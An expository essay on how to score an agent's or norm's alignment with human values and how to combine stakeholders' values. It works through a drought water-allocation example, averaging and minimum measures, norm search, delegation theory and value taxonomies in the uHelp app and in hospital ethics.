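# Choosing how to measure value alignment and combine stakeholders' values when agents have bounded rationality

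## What has to be decided, and where do the limits of rationality enter?

Value alignment is the problem of getting an artificial system to act according to human values. In this literature, a value is a standard, such as fairness or safety, by which people judge some states of the world or some actions to be better than others. Software cannot act on the word "fairness" alone, so somebody has to decide what counts as fair in a given setting, how to score the system's conduct against that definition, and what to do when people want different things.

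The designer, meaning whoever decides how the system will work, must choose an *alignment measure* and an *aggregation rule*. An alignment measure is a function that scores how well a rule, a strategy or a course of events serves a value. An aggregation rule is a function that turns several people's values, scores or rankings into one collective result. Both choices matter. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, propose a formula for the degree of alignment but concede that how people's preferences are combined can "profoundly influence the alignment outcome". A utilitarian rule adds up everyone's satisfaction, while an egalitarian rule goes by how the worst-off fare, so the same conduct may pass under one and fail under the other.

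### A district in drought

Suppose that after a year of little rain, a district lets a software agent decide how to allocate its reservoir's water each day. Farmers want to irrigate, households want to drink and wash, and a conservation group wants enough flow in the river to keep the fish alive. These are the *stakeholders*, meaning the people or groups whom the system affects and whose values it might take into account. The conflict is realistic. *Value-based Resource Matching with Fairness Criteria* (2024), which develops algorithms for water trading between farms, names farmers' welfare, the economy and the environment as things any drought allocation has to consider.

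Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation*, simulated a simpler version, and much of the vocabulary comes from their model. A tanker truck carries up to 60,000 litres at a time from a reservoir to four villages of 25, 260, 1,000 and 1,050 people. A *state* is a snapshot of the water per head in each village, the truck's position and its load. An *action* sends the truck somewhere and unloads a quantity of water. A *path* is a sequence of states linked by actions, and represents one way the drought may go. The value at stake is equity. Its *grounding*, or concrete and checkable meaning, is one minus the Gini index of water per person. The Gini index is a standard measure of inequality that equals 0 when everyone has the same amount, so perfect equality scores 1.

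No one has to accept that grounding. A farmer may hold that equity means water in proportion to the rights he owns. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (2025) partly supports this view, arguing that a rule that treats any two farmers as interchangeable is inappropriate because farmers usually own water rights that reflect their land and crops. It also holds that nobody can properly compare the benefits two farms get from their water. So farmers and households could agree that equity matters most but mean incompatible things by it.

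A person's *value system* consists of such groundings and the importance the person gives to each value. Giving a value more importance does not guarantee choosing the option that scores best on it. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driver who counts efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability. A route through the city scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability; the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Doubling the efficiency score and adding the other gives −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, so the driver takes the highway, although it is less efficient. They warn that the result depends on the units. If a larger unit of fuel halves the sustainability scores, the totals become −4.6 and −4.8, and the driver takes the city route instead. The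 conservation group's demand that the river should count for 40% therefore has no definite meaning until somebody fixes the scale for measuring the river's health.

A *norm* is a rule that governs behaviour by permitting actions, forbidding them or changing their results. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the last kind with a 20% income tax, under which people still receive their salaries but end up with less money. In the drought, a norm might forbid pumping when the river falls below a certain level, or put a surcharge on irrigation at noon. The *assessor*, a person or a program, then computes how well the norm serves a value. Sierra and colleagues propose a score that is roughly the average improvement per step over all the paths the norm leaves open.

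Choosing to average is a substantive decision. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) argue that some paths should be inadmissible however good their average, such as a schedule that is equitable overall but at some moment leaves people without water for basic needs. The result of aggregation can also depend on the order of operations. Suppose the farmers rate a norm at 0.2 for equity and 0.8 for river health, and the conservation group rates it the other way round. If the designer averages each group's two scores and then takes the less satisfied group, the norm gets 0.5. If the designer takes the lower rating on each value and then averages, it gets 0.2. Sierra and colleagues describe this dependence in general terms and note that plain averaging at both stages avoids it.

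### What "consensus" can mean

The term "consensus" is common in papers on aggregating stakeholders' values, but it has quite different meanings in them.

The demanding sense is unanimity, where every stakeholder holds, or comes to hold, the same view, such as the same grounding of equity and the same weight for the river. The method of Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues requires a mild form of this. It lets people weigh values differently but assumes a "consensus grounding function" that captures everyone's understanding of each value to an acceptable degree. They grant that this need not hold, and point to medicine as a field where society has more or less settled what autonomy and beneficence mean. The drought district has no such settled understanding of its values. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning from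 earlier work that unanimous consensus is "often neither possible nor desirable", because people may cluster around several different agreements and a single one may represent none of them.

In a much weaker sense, a consensus is a computed compromise, closer to an average than to an agreement. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) treats aggregation as a regression problem, where the aim is to find the value system closest to those of all the individuals. The chosen measure of distance encodes an ethical principle, ranging from utilitarian to egalitarian. Applied to the European Values Study, a large survey, the method yields different "consensus value systems" for different principles. One population can therefore have several consensuses, and no respondent needs to have accepted any of them.

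Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues propose a method somewhere in between. Each participant states a value system and how far he or she would be willing to move from it. The algorithm then forms groups, each with a shared value system that stays within every member's limits, and does not force people who won't compromise to join. In two case studies with real data, participants ended up with agreements substantially closer to their own value systems than under existing methods, but this is easier to achieve with several agreements than with one. The method involves more consent than a regression does, though the algorithm infers acceptance from limits that people declared beforehand. The district also has only one reservoir, so if the farmers form one group and the households another, somebody still has to set tomorrow's release.

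Lastly, people can accept a procedure without agreeing on its results. The farmers and the conservation group might never share a grounding of equity, yet both might let an elected water council choose one each season, and abide by the choice when they lose. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) comes close to this view. LaCroix asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to get there. He argues that the answer has to come from institutions that determine how developers set objectives and how affected communities can contest them. He separates shareholders, such as the company that sells the allocation software, from the stakeholders who live with the software's effects.

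Evidence for one kind of consensus is poor evidence for another. A designer who has computed a compromise still does not know whether the farmers would sign it, or whether they would accept losing a vote on it.

### Best action, good enough action, best program

So far we have assumed that the stakeholders know their values and express them correctly, that the assessor calculates whatever the measure requires, and that the agent finds the best-scoring allocation. Real people and machines do none of this reliably.

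Researchers have begun to include cognitive limits in the definition of alignment. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 172 papers and defines alignment as an ongoing process in which people and machines work out what abstract values require in different settings and try to put them into practice. They must do this while "managing the cognitive limits of both humans and AI agents" and weighing the conflicting demands of different groups' values. Cognitive processes in humans and AI are one of the review's six themes, and the share of papers that mention each theme stayed broadly constant over the years.

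The definition is the reviewers' synthesis, not a count of how 172 papers define the term. The reviewers complain that many existing definitions are shallow or missing. Their search ended in November 2023 and covered English-language computer science. A single coder worked through only 85 of the papers in full. The reviewers also required papers from the main search to discuss the challenges of alignment, which probably favoured work that takes limits seriously. Still, the definition is a peer-reviewed attempt to say what the field means by its central term, and it includes both limits and disagreement.

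The theory of such limits is much older. Classically, a rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the best average outcome according to its own beliefs and preferences. Russell and Subramanian object in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing an action takes computation, and computation takes time, so perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. The economist Herbert Simon had earlier proposed studying *bounded rationality* instead, meaning decision-making with limited information, time and computing power. In his main model, *satisficing*, the decision-maker sets an "aspiration level" in advance, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that meets it.

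A water manager could satisfice by trying schedules and stopping at the first that gives every resident 100 litres a day, the minimum objective in Spanish regulations. This saves a lot of searching. It also makes setting the aspiration level an ethical decision, because somebody has to choose the 100 litres and decide whether the river gets a minimum as well. Russell and Subramanian make a different criticism, that satisficing describes many real decision-makers but never became a general theory of how to design one.

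They consider two other repairs before offering their own. An agent might be "calculatively" rational, meaning that it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began to think. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Or the agent might maximise expected utility after accounting for the utility lost to deliberation, which the statistician I. J. Good called type II rationality. But working out how much to deliberate is itself a computation, often harder than the original problem.

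*Bounded optimality*, their own proposal, changes what the designer optimises. Let $M$ be a machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs that can run on it, and $E$ the environment. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

$$l^{*} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E),$$

where $V$ stands for how well the program performs when it runs on that machine in that environment, delays included. The maximum ranges over programs, and there is no separate demand that each action be the best one available.

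Suppose the drought agent must set each day's release by six in the morning and has an hour of computing time. An exhaustive planner would need three days. A stored table of rules gives an answer in a second, but the release is usually slightly off, and someone with more time could find a better one. If no program that runs within the hour does better over the whole season, the table is still bounded-optimal, and its daily errors are not evidence of bad design. Russell and Subramanian show that such programs can exist by constructing them for a simple class of machines, using automated mail sorting as the illustration, a task quite different from managing a reservoir. Bounded optimality also takes $V$ as given. A designer can use it to identify which program best serves a measure on the available hardware, but the measure, including the rule that combines the stakeholders' values, must come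 from elsewhere.

Cognitive scientists apply a related idea to people, which they call *resource rationality*. A mental shortcut is rational in this sense if it makes about the best use of the time, memory and attention a person has. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, similarly suggests judging the decisions of present-day AI agents relative to the information and resources they had at the time. These agents decide what to do and also how much computation, money and human attention to use in deciding.

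### Where the limits enter

The limits of rationality enter first with the stakeholders. A designer who wants to know how much the farmers care about the river could ask them or infer it from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring people's goals from their behaviour, conventionally on the assumption that the behaviour is optimal for those goals. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues likewise assume that they can observe rational choices. But a farmer may keep his father's irrigation schedule because rethinking it would take days that he does not have at harvest, and that may be a sensible use of his attention. A program that treats the schedule as his considered choice will infer that he hardly cares about the river, and will pass this on to the aggregation rule as his value system. The researchers acknowledge that people may not reach moral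 judgments by weighing values at all. They tested their method in two simulated settings, which does not show how large the error would be with real farmers.

The assessor has too many paths to examine. With only three possible releases a day, a thirty-day month contains 3<sup>30</sup>, or about 206 trillion, paths. Sierra and colleagues admit that going through all of them is "not an efficient approach" and propose drawing a random sample of paths of limited length. Barez and Torr also list the number of paths as a limitation of their formula. A sample will usually give a fair estimate of the average, but it may well miss the rare path on which a village's tank runs dry. Capping paths at thirty days also excludes anything that happens later.

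Finally, the agent has to act. In the tanker simulation, the simplest policy picks the most equitable next state. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) wanted to let the truck accept slightly less equity now for more later. They found that this makes good policies considerably harder to compute, so they trained the agent by trial and error instead of solving for the optimum. Reaching agreement also takes time, and the district needs a release every morning whether or not the talks have finished. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues note that negotiation scales poorly and often fails when the population is large or the differences are substantial.

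Limits on rationality can also make agreement easier. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both betrayed. If they play a fixed number of rounds and can reason without limit, the only equilibrium is betrayal in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem of Neyman's showing that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists when the players' memory is restricted, so that the number of internal states each has is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

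## How can alignment with a value be measured?

Suppose for now that only one person's view of one value counts and that the assessor has unlimited computing time. Even then, there are several sensible ways to score a norm, and they can rank the same two norms in opposite orders.

### Building the score

Sierra and colleagues describe the world as a *labelled transition system* $(S, A, T)$, where $S$ is the set of possible states, $A$ the set of actions and $T$ the set of possible steps. A step $(s, a, s')$ means that action $a$ can take the world from state $s$ to state $s'$. In the drought district, the action might be releasing 500 cubic metres to the farms, and the two states might be the water levels on Monday and Tuesday.

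A value is represented as a preference between states. For a person $\alpha$ and a value $v$, the function $\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(s, s')$ gives a number from −1 to 1. It is positive if $\alpha$ considers $s'$ better than $s$ by the standard of $v$, negative if worse, and 0 if equally good. The number should depend only on properties of the states that are relevant to the value. In the researchers' example, someone who values equality between men and women looks at pay and parental leave, and doesn't care whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000.

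A norm $n$ removes some steps or changes where they lead. The alignment of the norm with the value is the average preference over all the steps on all the paths that are possible under the norm:

$$\mathrm{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n,v} = \frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{d=1}^{|p|}\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(p_{d-1},\,p_{d})}{\sum_{p}|p|}$$

Here $|p|$ is the number of steps in path $p$, and $p_d$ is the state after step $d$. To compare two norms, the assessor subtracts one score from the other.

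Every step has the same weight, so an improbable path on which the dam bursts counts as much as an ordinary one. Sierra and colleagues call this an initial proposal and suggest that a designer could give less weight to improbable paths, give more weight to the distant future, or account for how much the preferences fluctuate.

Measured alignment depends heavily on the preference function, as a test case from Sierra and colleagues shows. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. In each round, both get 6 points if they cooperate and 3 if they betray each other. If only one betrays, he gets 9 and the other gets nothing. Sierra and colleagues compare three norms: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes 5 points from a gain of 9, 3 from a gain of 6 and nothing from smaller gains. They try four readings of "equality", which range from wanting a smaller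 relative gap, however many points one loses, to wanting more points for oneself.

If a player who always cooperates faces one who betrays in five of the ten rounds, they end with 30 and 75 points without tax, a gap of 60% of the larger sum. The flat tax leaves them with 20 and 50, the same relative gap, and the incremental tax leaves them with 15 and 35, a gap of 57%. Someone who cares about the relative gap prefers the incremental tax and is indifferent between the other two norms. A cooperator who cares about his own total prefers no tax, then the flat tax, then the incremental one. Sierra and colleagues report both orders from their simulations, using the same measure and norms but different meanings of "equality".

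### The average step and the average path

Barez and Torr use the same ingredients but average twice, first within each path and then across paths:

$$D^{\alpha}_{n,v} = \frac{1}{|P_n|}\sum_{p \in P_n}\frac{1}{|p|}\sum_{d=1}^{|p|}\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(p_{d-1},\,p_{d})$$

where $P_n$ is the set of paths under the norm. If all paths have the same length, this equals the pooled score of Sierra and colleagues. Otherwise the two can differ even in sign.

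Suppose a pumping rule can play out in two ways. Either a storm ends the drought after a week, which is one step of +0.6 for the health of the river, or the drought lasts four weeks, each a step of −0.2. Pooling the five steps gives (0.6 − 0.8)/5 = −0.04. Averaging within each path first gives +0.6 and −0.2, and the mean of those is +0.2. Whether the rule counts as aligned or misaligned therefore depends on how the designer averages the steps.

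The first figure, the pooled score, is the average change per week. The second, the twice-averaged score, is the average pace of change in a drought picked at random, which is not the same as the average change over a whole drought. By the end, the river is 0.6 better off in one case and 0.8 worse off in the other, so if both are equally likely, the expected change is −0.1. The pooled score always has the same sign as this expected change, because its numerator is the sum of the path totals. The twice-averaged score may have a different sign, because dividing each path's total by its length shrinks a long decline more than a short recovery. That is a good reason to pool the steps when paths differ in length, at least if step scores can be added. Barez and Torr warn in a footnote that preferences might not be additive.

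The conflict disappears if every path has a fixed number of steps, as in the version of the formula that Sierra and colleagues recommend for practical use. If the district counts the three weeks after the storm as steps of 0, both formulas give −0.025.

### Getting better and being good

Barez and Torr illustrate their measure with a self-driving car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. Under the norm "always drive slow", the car stays safe, so its safety doesn't change and the norm scores 0. Under "drive fast when safe", the car can go from safe to unsafe, a change of −0.2, and from there to an accident, a change of −0.4. They report an average of about −0.22 over four possible paths and conclude that driving slowly is better aligned with safety.

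The ranking is sensible, but the score of 0 is awkward. A norm that kept the car wrecked forever would also score 0, because the car's condition wouldn't change.

Readers cannot reproduce the −0.22 with certainty because Barez and Torr do not list the four paths. One set comes close, with a mean of −0.225: the car stays safe (0), goes from safe to unsafe (−0.2), goes from unsafe to an accident (−0.4), or does both in a row (−0.3 on average). But the third path begins in the unsafe state, and the first breaks this norm, because the only step Barez and Torr list from safe to safe requires driving slowly.

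It seems more natural to follow the car for two steps from the safe state. Barez and Torr give a probability of 0.8 for the step from safe to unsafe and 0.6 for the step from unsafe to an accident. If the car otherwise stays in its current state, there are again four paths. Their mean score is −0.125 with equal weights and about −0.19 when weighted by probability. The paper is also inconsistent about signs, since in one place it defines a positive preference to mean that the *first* state is better. None of this changes the ranking, because no step under the fast norm makes the car safer. But the size of the score depends on these details, and a designer would need the size to weigh safety against efficiency.

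The alternative is to score how good the states are. Safety levels of 1 for safe, 0.8 for unsafe and 0.4 for an accident fit the changes above. The slow car then averages 1, a car that goes from safe to unsafe to an accident averages 0.73, and the permanently wrecked car averages 0.4.

Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, measure levels instead of change for a similar reason. They apply the formula of Sierra and colleagues to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both players start with nothing and so are perfectly equal. Compared with that starting state, equality could only get worse. They therefore let the preference depend on the later state alone, so that it is 1 when both players have the same wealth and −1 when one has everything. Under this measure, two players who always betray each other and two who always cooperate both get a perfect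 score, although the cooperators earn twice as much. Anyone who also cares about prosperity has to add it as another value.

Measures of change have a less obvious property. Suppose each state $s$ has a level $f_v(s)$, and the preference between two states is the difference between their levels. Sierra and colleagues' gap-based reading of equality has this form. Along a path of $l$ steps, everything in between cancels:

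$$\sum_{d=1}^{l}\big[f_v(s_d) - f_v(s_{d-1})\big] = f_v(s_l) - f_v(s_0)$$

A village whose tank is empty all July and full again in August gets the same score as one whose tank stayed full. If all paths start in the same state and have the same length, the measure ranks norms in the same order as the average final level does.

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, explicitly use the final level, defining alignment as the expected value of $f_v$ in the last state of a path. They also mention that an assessor could take the average or minimum of $f_v$ over all the states visited.

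### One bad year

Suppose one allocation schedule gives the district an equity of 0.7 every year for four years. Another gives 0.9 in three of those years and 0.3 in the other, which may or may not be the last.

| Score | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7 every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Lowest level | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Final level | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
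| Average change per step | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The uneven schedule scores higher if alignment is measured by the average, no matter when the bad year falls, but much lower if it is measured by the minimum. If only the final level counts, the result depends on whether the district has recovered by the time the assessment ends.

The minimum also has a weakness because it depends only on the worst moment. A schedule with one year at 0.69 and perfect equity in every other year would score lower than the one that stays at 0.7. When a norm allows several paths, someone has to decide whether to average their worst moments or use only the lowest of them.

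Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep the average but rule out some paths beforehand. They call such a rule a *value-admissible behaviour*. Given a set of paths $P$ and a level function $f_v$, it picks out the subset $B(P, f_v)$ from which the agent may choose. They define three:

- Under *local* behaviour, every step must lead to the best state available at that moment.
- Under *ε-local* behaviour, every step must lead to a state whose level is within ε of the best one available.
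- Under *τ-constrained* behaviour, every state reached must have a level of at least τ.

The local rule is based on legal requirements to keep the distribution equitable at all times. The ε gives the agent some leeway at each step separately, so small concessions can add up along a path.

Suppose today's possible releases would lead to equity levels of 0.80, 0.77 and 0.60. The local rule allows only the first, the ε-local rule with an ε of 0.05 allows the first two, and a threshold τ of 0.55 allows all three. If the drought gets worse and the levels drop to 0.50, 0.47 and 0.30, the local and ε-local rules allow the same releases as before, but no release meets the threshold. A designer who sets an absolute floor must also decide what the agent should do when it can't be met. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues apply the floor less strictly than the definition requires, by training the agent to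 keep violations as rare as possible.

Such constraints were meant to secure water for basic needs, but requiring a minimum level of equity does not do this. If every villager has only ten litres a day, the Gini index is 0 and equity is perfect. To protect basic needs, the district has to set a minimum number of litres per person.

A threshold can also express how much a value matters. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) treats each value as a goal that an agent can satisfy to a degree, with a threshold at which the agent is content. An agent that cares more about equality has a higher threshold, so it acts on less inequality, as measured by the Gini index. This is close to Simon's satisficing and quite different from the weights in the driver's choice of route, where enough efficiency could always make up for a loss of sustainability. With thresholds,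 an agent that has met every goal has no reason to trade one value for another.

### Scoring actions instead of outcomes

All the measures so far score a norm by its outcomes. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) instead derives a norm's score from how praiseworthy it is to perform or skip the action the norm regulates. It defines a value as two functions, one rating performing an action and the other rating skipping it, each from −1 to 1. An obligation promotes a value if the action is good to perform and bad to skip, a permission does if the action is good to perform, and a prohibition does if the action is good to skip and bad to perform.

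Their running example is a game in which agents come across rubbish and can kick it aside or clean it up. An optimisation program picks the best-aligned set of norms that contains no conflicts or redundancies. For instance, a duty to clean up all the rubbish one sees makes a duty to clean up rubbish in one's way redundant.

An action-based score saves the assessor from looking at paths, but it can miss how people respond to a rule. Suppose the district bans irrigation at noon, when much of the water evaporates. The ban gets a good action-based score. If the farmers respond by pumping twice as much at night, that score stays the same, whereas a path-based score would fall. However, a path-based score is only as good as the forecast of what farmers will do.

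Montes and Sierra (2022) object that earlier work by Serramia and others takes a norm's support for a value as an input to the program without justifying it. The 2023 paper partly answers this objection by deriving that support from judgments about actions. Those judgments still need a source, as does the preference function in the other approach.

### Searching for the best-scoring norm

Once norms have scores, a program can look for the best one. Montes and Sierra's 2022 paper sets this up as a search for

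$$N^{*} = \arg\max_{N} \mathrm{Algn}_{N,V},$$

where $N$ is a complete set of norms and $V$ the set of values. The designer writes the norms with adjustable numbers in them, defines a function for each value, and leaves the numbers to the program.

The example society has 200 agents, ten of whom try to evade taxes. Twelve numbers can be adjusted: a tax rate for each fifth of the wealth ranking, each fifth's share of the redistributed money, the probability of catching an evader (at most one half) and the size of the fine. Equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index at the end of the path. Fairness means that evaders should end up poor, so its measure depends on the proportion of them in the poorest fifth.

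The search uses a *genetic algorithm*, a method modelled loosely on breeding. The program begins with random tax codes and simulates each one. It draws two at random and keeps the better one as a parent, picks a second parent the same way, and blends their numbers into new codes. A few of the best codes survive unchanged into the next generation. The program stops when a code passes a high threshold or after a set number of rounds. In practice, then, the search satisfices, accepting a code that is good enough, although the formula specifies a maximum.

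A program that optimises a score will exploit whatever the score leaves out. The fairness function depends on rank alone, so it gives the same score whether evaders are destitute or only a cent poorer than everybody else. The formula that combines equality and fairness is more troublesome. Montes and Sierra multiply the two scores, and make the product negative when both are negative so that two failures don't count as a success. If equality stays at −0.9 while fairness rises from −0.1 to 0.9, the combined score *falls* from −0.09 to −0.81. This does no harm if the search reaches tax codes that do well on both values, but until then it can steer the program away from improvements.

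The paper offers two tools for examining the winning norms. The *Shapley value*, a way of dividing credit among the members of a coalition, estimates how much each norm contributes to the score. The second tool measures how norms chosen for one value perform on the others. Both use the same value functions as the search, so neither would reveal that a function misrepresents the value.

### Whether to rely on the agent at all

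A norm's alignment score is not enough to decide whether to hand decisions over to a machine. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines how a *principal* should decide whether to delegate to an agent whose values may differ from hers. Besides the agent's values, she must consider its accuracy (how good its beliefs are) and its *reach* (which options and problems are open to it). For example, people let advisers manage their investments, despite fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers know more.

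A principal can justify delegating every possible decision to an agent only under strict conditions. If the two have the same values, Dorst and colleagues prove that she must *totally trust* the agent. This means that for any quantity $X$ and threshold $t$, if she learns that the agent expects $X$ to be at least $t$, she must come to expect this too. Herrmann and colleagues extend the result to agents whose values differ from the principal's. Under some technical assumptions, once she learns what the agent believes and wants, she must agree with how it ranks the options. A water authority is unlikely to meet this condition with its software.

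Much less is needed when every decision is whether to accept a gamble. The loss $L$ is the expected size of the mistakes, which are losing gambles accepted and winning gambles refused. The gain $G$ is the expected size of the winning gambles accepted. The researchers' rule is to delegate if $L - G$ is no higher for the agent than for the principal, with each score calculated over the problems that party would face.

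In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. She always opens it, for an expected payoff of 2 and a score of −2, where lower scores are better. Bob knows one number that is not in the box, but he values opening it at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, so he sometimes takes the −5 and sometimes leaves an 8. They put his score at −0.92, which is worse than Alice's, so she should decide for herself. Applying their definitions to the twelve cases they list gives Bob a score of −1 instead, which is still worse than Alice's.

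The margin is misleading, however, because Bob would earn Alice 1.92 on average, hardly less than the 2 she gets alone. A winning box that the agent refuses to open counts twice in $L - G$, once as a loss and once because it is missing from the gains. This can even make the rule reject an agent who would earn Alice more than she gets alone. An agent who knows exactly what is in the box, but dislikes opening boxes so much that he does so only for the 8, would earn her 2.67 on average. Yet his score is −1.67, so by the rule she should not delegate to him. The paper's simpler criterion for cases where both parties face the same problems, which compares $L$ alone, gives the right answer. Where the problems differ, a principal who wants the highest expected payoff would do better to compare expected payoffs directly.

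The argument about reach still holds after that correction. In another example, Bob has the same values and beliefs as Alice but can also open two boxes that always pay. The expected payoff rises from 0.67 to 1.9 per box, so Alice could pay him a fee and still be better off. Likewise, the water authority might leave routine releases to the software and handle emergencies itself, if the software forecasts demand better than the staff do and its mistakes are small. To calculate this, the authority needs to estimate which problems will come up and how the software will behave in them. The theory also treats both parties as ideal maximisers of expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues admit that this is rarely true in practice and present it as a benchmark.

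### What the designer takes on

A designer who measures change judges a system against its starting point. This works for deciding which of two norms would help this district more from where it is now, but it is a poor way to certify a system, because a district whose equity rises from 0.2 to 0.5 will outscore one that stays at 0.9. Measuring the final level means choosing an end date and ignoring any harm that is over by then.

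A designer who measures alignment with an average accepts that good months can offset bad ones, even if different people live through them. Using a minimum or a floor prevents this, but may sacrifice a lot of average equity for a tiny gain at the worst moment. If the designer scores actions, his judgment about noon irrigation has to hold whatever the farmers do next. A decision to delegate is based on the principal's own utilities, so it doesn't establish alignment for people who don't share them.

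For the drought district, the most defensible combination is probably to set a minimum number of litres per person and, once that minimum is met, aim for the highest average level of equity. This protects basic needs directly and gives credit for maintaining a good situation. But the designer has to choose the minimum, and in a dry year farmers will lose irrigation water to keep everyone above it.

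## Should stakeholders decide how alignment is measured?

In the drought district, the designer made choices such as the formula for equity and the minimum number of litres. The people who live with the results could make these choices instead. A farmer knows what a dry field costs him, but he probably has no view on how many simulated droughts a program should average. So it may make sense for stakeholders to decide some parts of the measure but not others.

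### From a word to a checkable property

In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) represent a value as a *taxonomy*, a diagram that gets more specific from top to bottom. An abstract label such as "fairness" is at the top, narrower ideas such as "balanced give and take" come below it, and the bottom row consists of groundings, which they call *properties*. An idea can belong under several others, as equal treatment does under both social justice and equality.

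Each entry can also have a number for its importance, in their example from −1 (opposed) to 1. People find it hard to rate every entry, so a program fills in the missing numbers. For this it needs a rule $A$ that turns the importance of the entries directly below an idea into the importance of the idea itself. Osman and d'Inverno set three conditions:

- *Symmetry*: the order of the entries makes no difference.
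- *Idempotence*: if all the entries have the same importance, the idea above them has it too.
- *Monotonicity*: raising the importance of an entry never lowers the result.

Idempotence and monotonicity together keep the result within the range of the entries. Let $m$ be the lowest importance among them and $M$ the highest. Lowering every entry to $m$ cannot raise the result, and raising every entry to $M$ cannot lower it, so

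$$m = A(m,\dots,m) \le A(i_1,\dots,i_k) \le A(M,\dots,M) = M.$$

Symmetry means that an entry's place in the list doesn't affect how much it counts. Rules that meet all three conditions are called averaging operators.

The median, the minimum and the maximum all qualify, as does the ordinary mean that the name suggests. If two entries have importance 0.9 and 0.1, the idea above them could have importance 0.5 (mean or median), 0.1 (minimum) or 0.9 (maximum). Osman and d'Inverno leave the choice open and use the mean in their example. *MedConstBench* (2026), a test of how written principles steer language models in medical ethics, also takes equally weighted averages of ratings, first across judges and later across four ethical principles. An answer with full marks on three principles and none on justice therefore gets three quarters of the marks.

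### Two communities, two kinds of fairness

uHelp is an app through which people find help with everyday tasks, such as someone to cover a shift or lend them chairs for a party. Its developers held design meetings with prospective users, and fairness emerged as an important value. The first community, a group of single mothers, took it to mean balanced give and take, because they wanted to avoid members who ask for help and never offer any. The developers later talked to a community that supports older people, who mostly ask for help without volunteering. Balanced give and take went against this community's values. It took fairness to mean that the volunteers share the work evenly.

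A designer who had enforced the mothers' rule throughout the app would have cut older people off from the help the second community exists to give, which is a good reason to ask users what they mean by a value.

Even then, people may need to see a measure in use before they can tell whether it is the right one. A measure of balanced give and take could compare a member's requests with how often she offers help, or with how often others choose her to help. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a community that starts by counting only the times a member is chosen. It finds that volunteers whom nobody picks can no longer ask for anything, so it adds the comparison with offers.

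In their account, stakeholders agree on the ideas and engineers define the properties. One of their own formulas shows the risk. It defines balanced give and take as requests divided by offers being *greater* than 1. Someone who has asked ten times and offered twice satisfies this with a ratio of 5, while someone who has asked twice and offered ten times fails with a ratio of 0.2. The formula for the degree of satisfaction has the same problem and gives the generous member −0.8. This is presumably a slip, since the text describes the opposite, but software that used it would favour the people whom the mothers wanted to avoid. Any of the mothers could have caught the mistake by looking at those two members' scores, without reading the formula.

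### Values set by an institution

Taxonomies can also be built from the top down. Osman and d'Inverno mention projects with doctors and firefighters in which institutions had already defined the relevant values. At Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, the starting point is the four standard principles of biomedical ethics: beneficence (benefiting the patient), non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy and justice.

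*Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of cases built around the hospital's scale of treatment intensity, which runs from level 1, treatment without limits, to level 5, comfort care for the dying. Each case records the patient's condition before and after an action, and whether the action promoted, demoted or did not affect each of seven values. The seven are the four principles; cost efficiency, which counts as a hospital value; and symptom control and better quality of life, which count as patient values. The doctors supplied all seven, including the patient values.

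Whoever draws up the list of values influences the alignment score before anyone chooses a formula. In one case, a 73-year-old with complex chronic disease and less than six months to live was at level 4, which allows symptom control and palliative care. A doctor inserted an abdominal catheter to make the patient more comfortable. The doctors who labelled the case judged that this promoted autonomy, beneficence, symptom control and quality of life, but demoted non-maleficence, justice and cost efficiency. If each promotion counts as +1 and each demotion as −1, the total is 0 for the four principles (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice) and +1 for all seven values. The patient's comfort can count three times in the longer list, under beneficence, symptom control and quality of life. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that the basic values and patient values overlap.

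A list of principles also leaves open what each principle means in practice. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested eleven language models on conflicts between the same four principles and found that justice dominated their choices. "Justice" usually meant equal distribution, and less often distribution by need or equity. A count of how often a model chose justice would not show which of these it meant.

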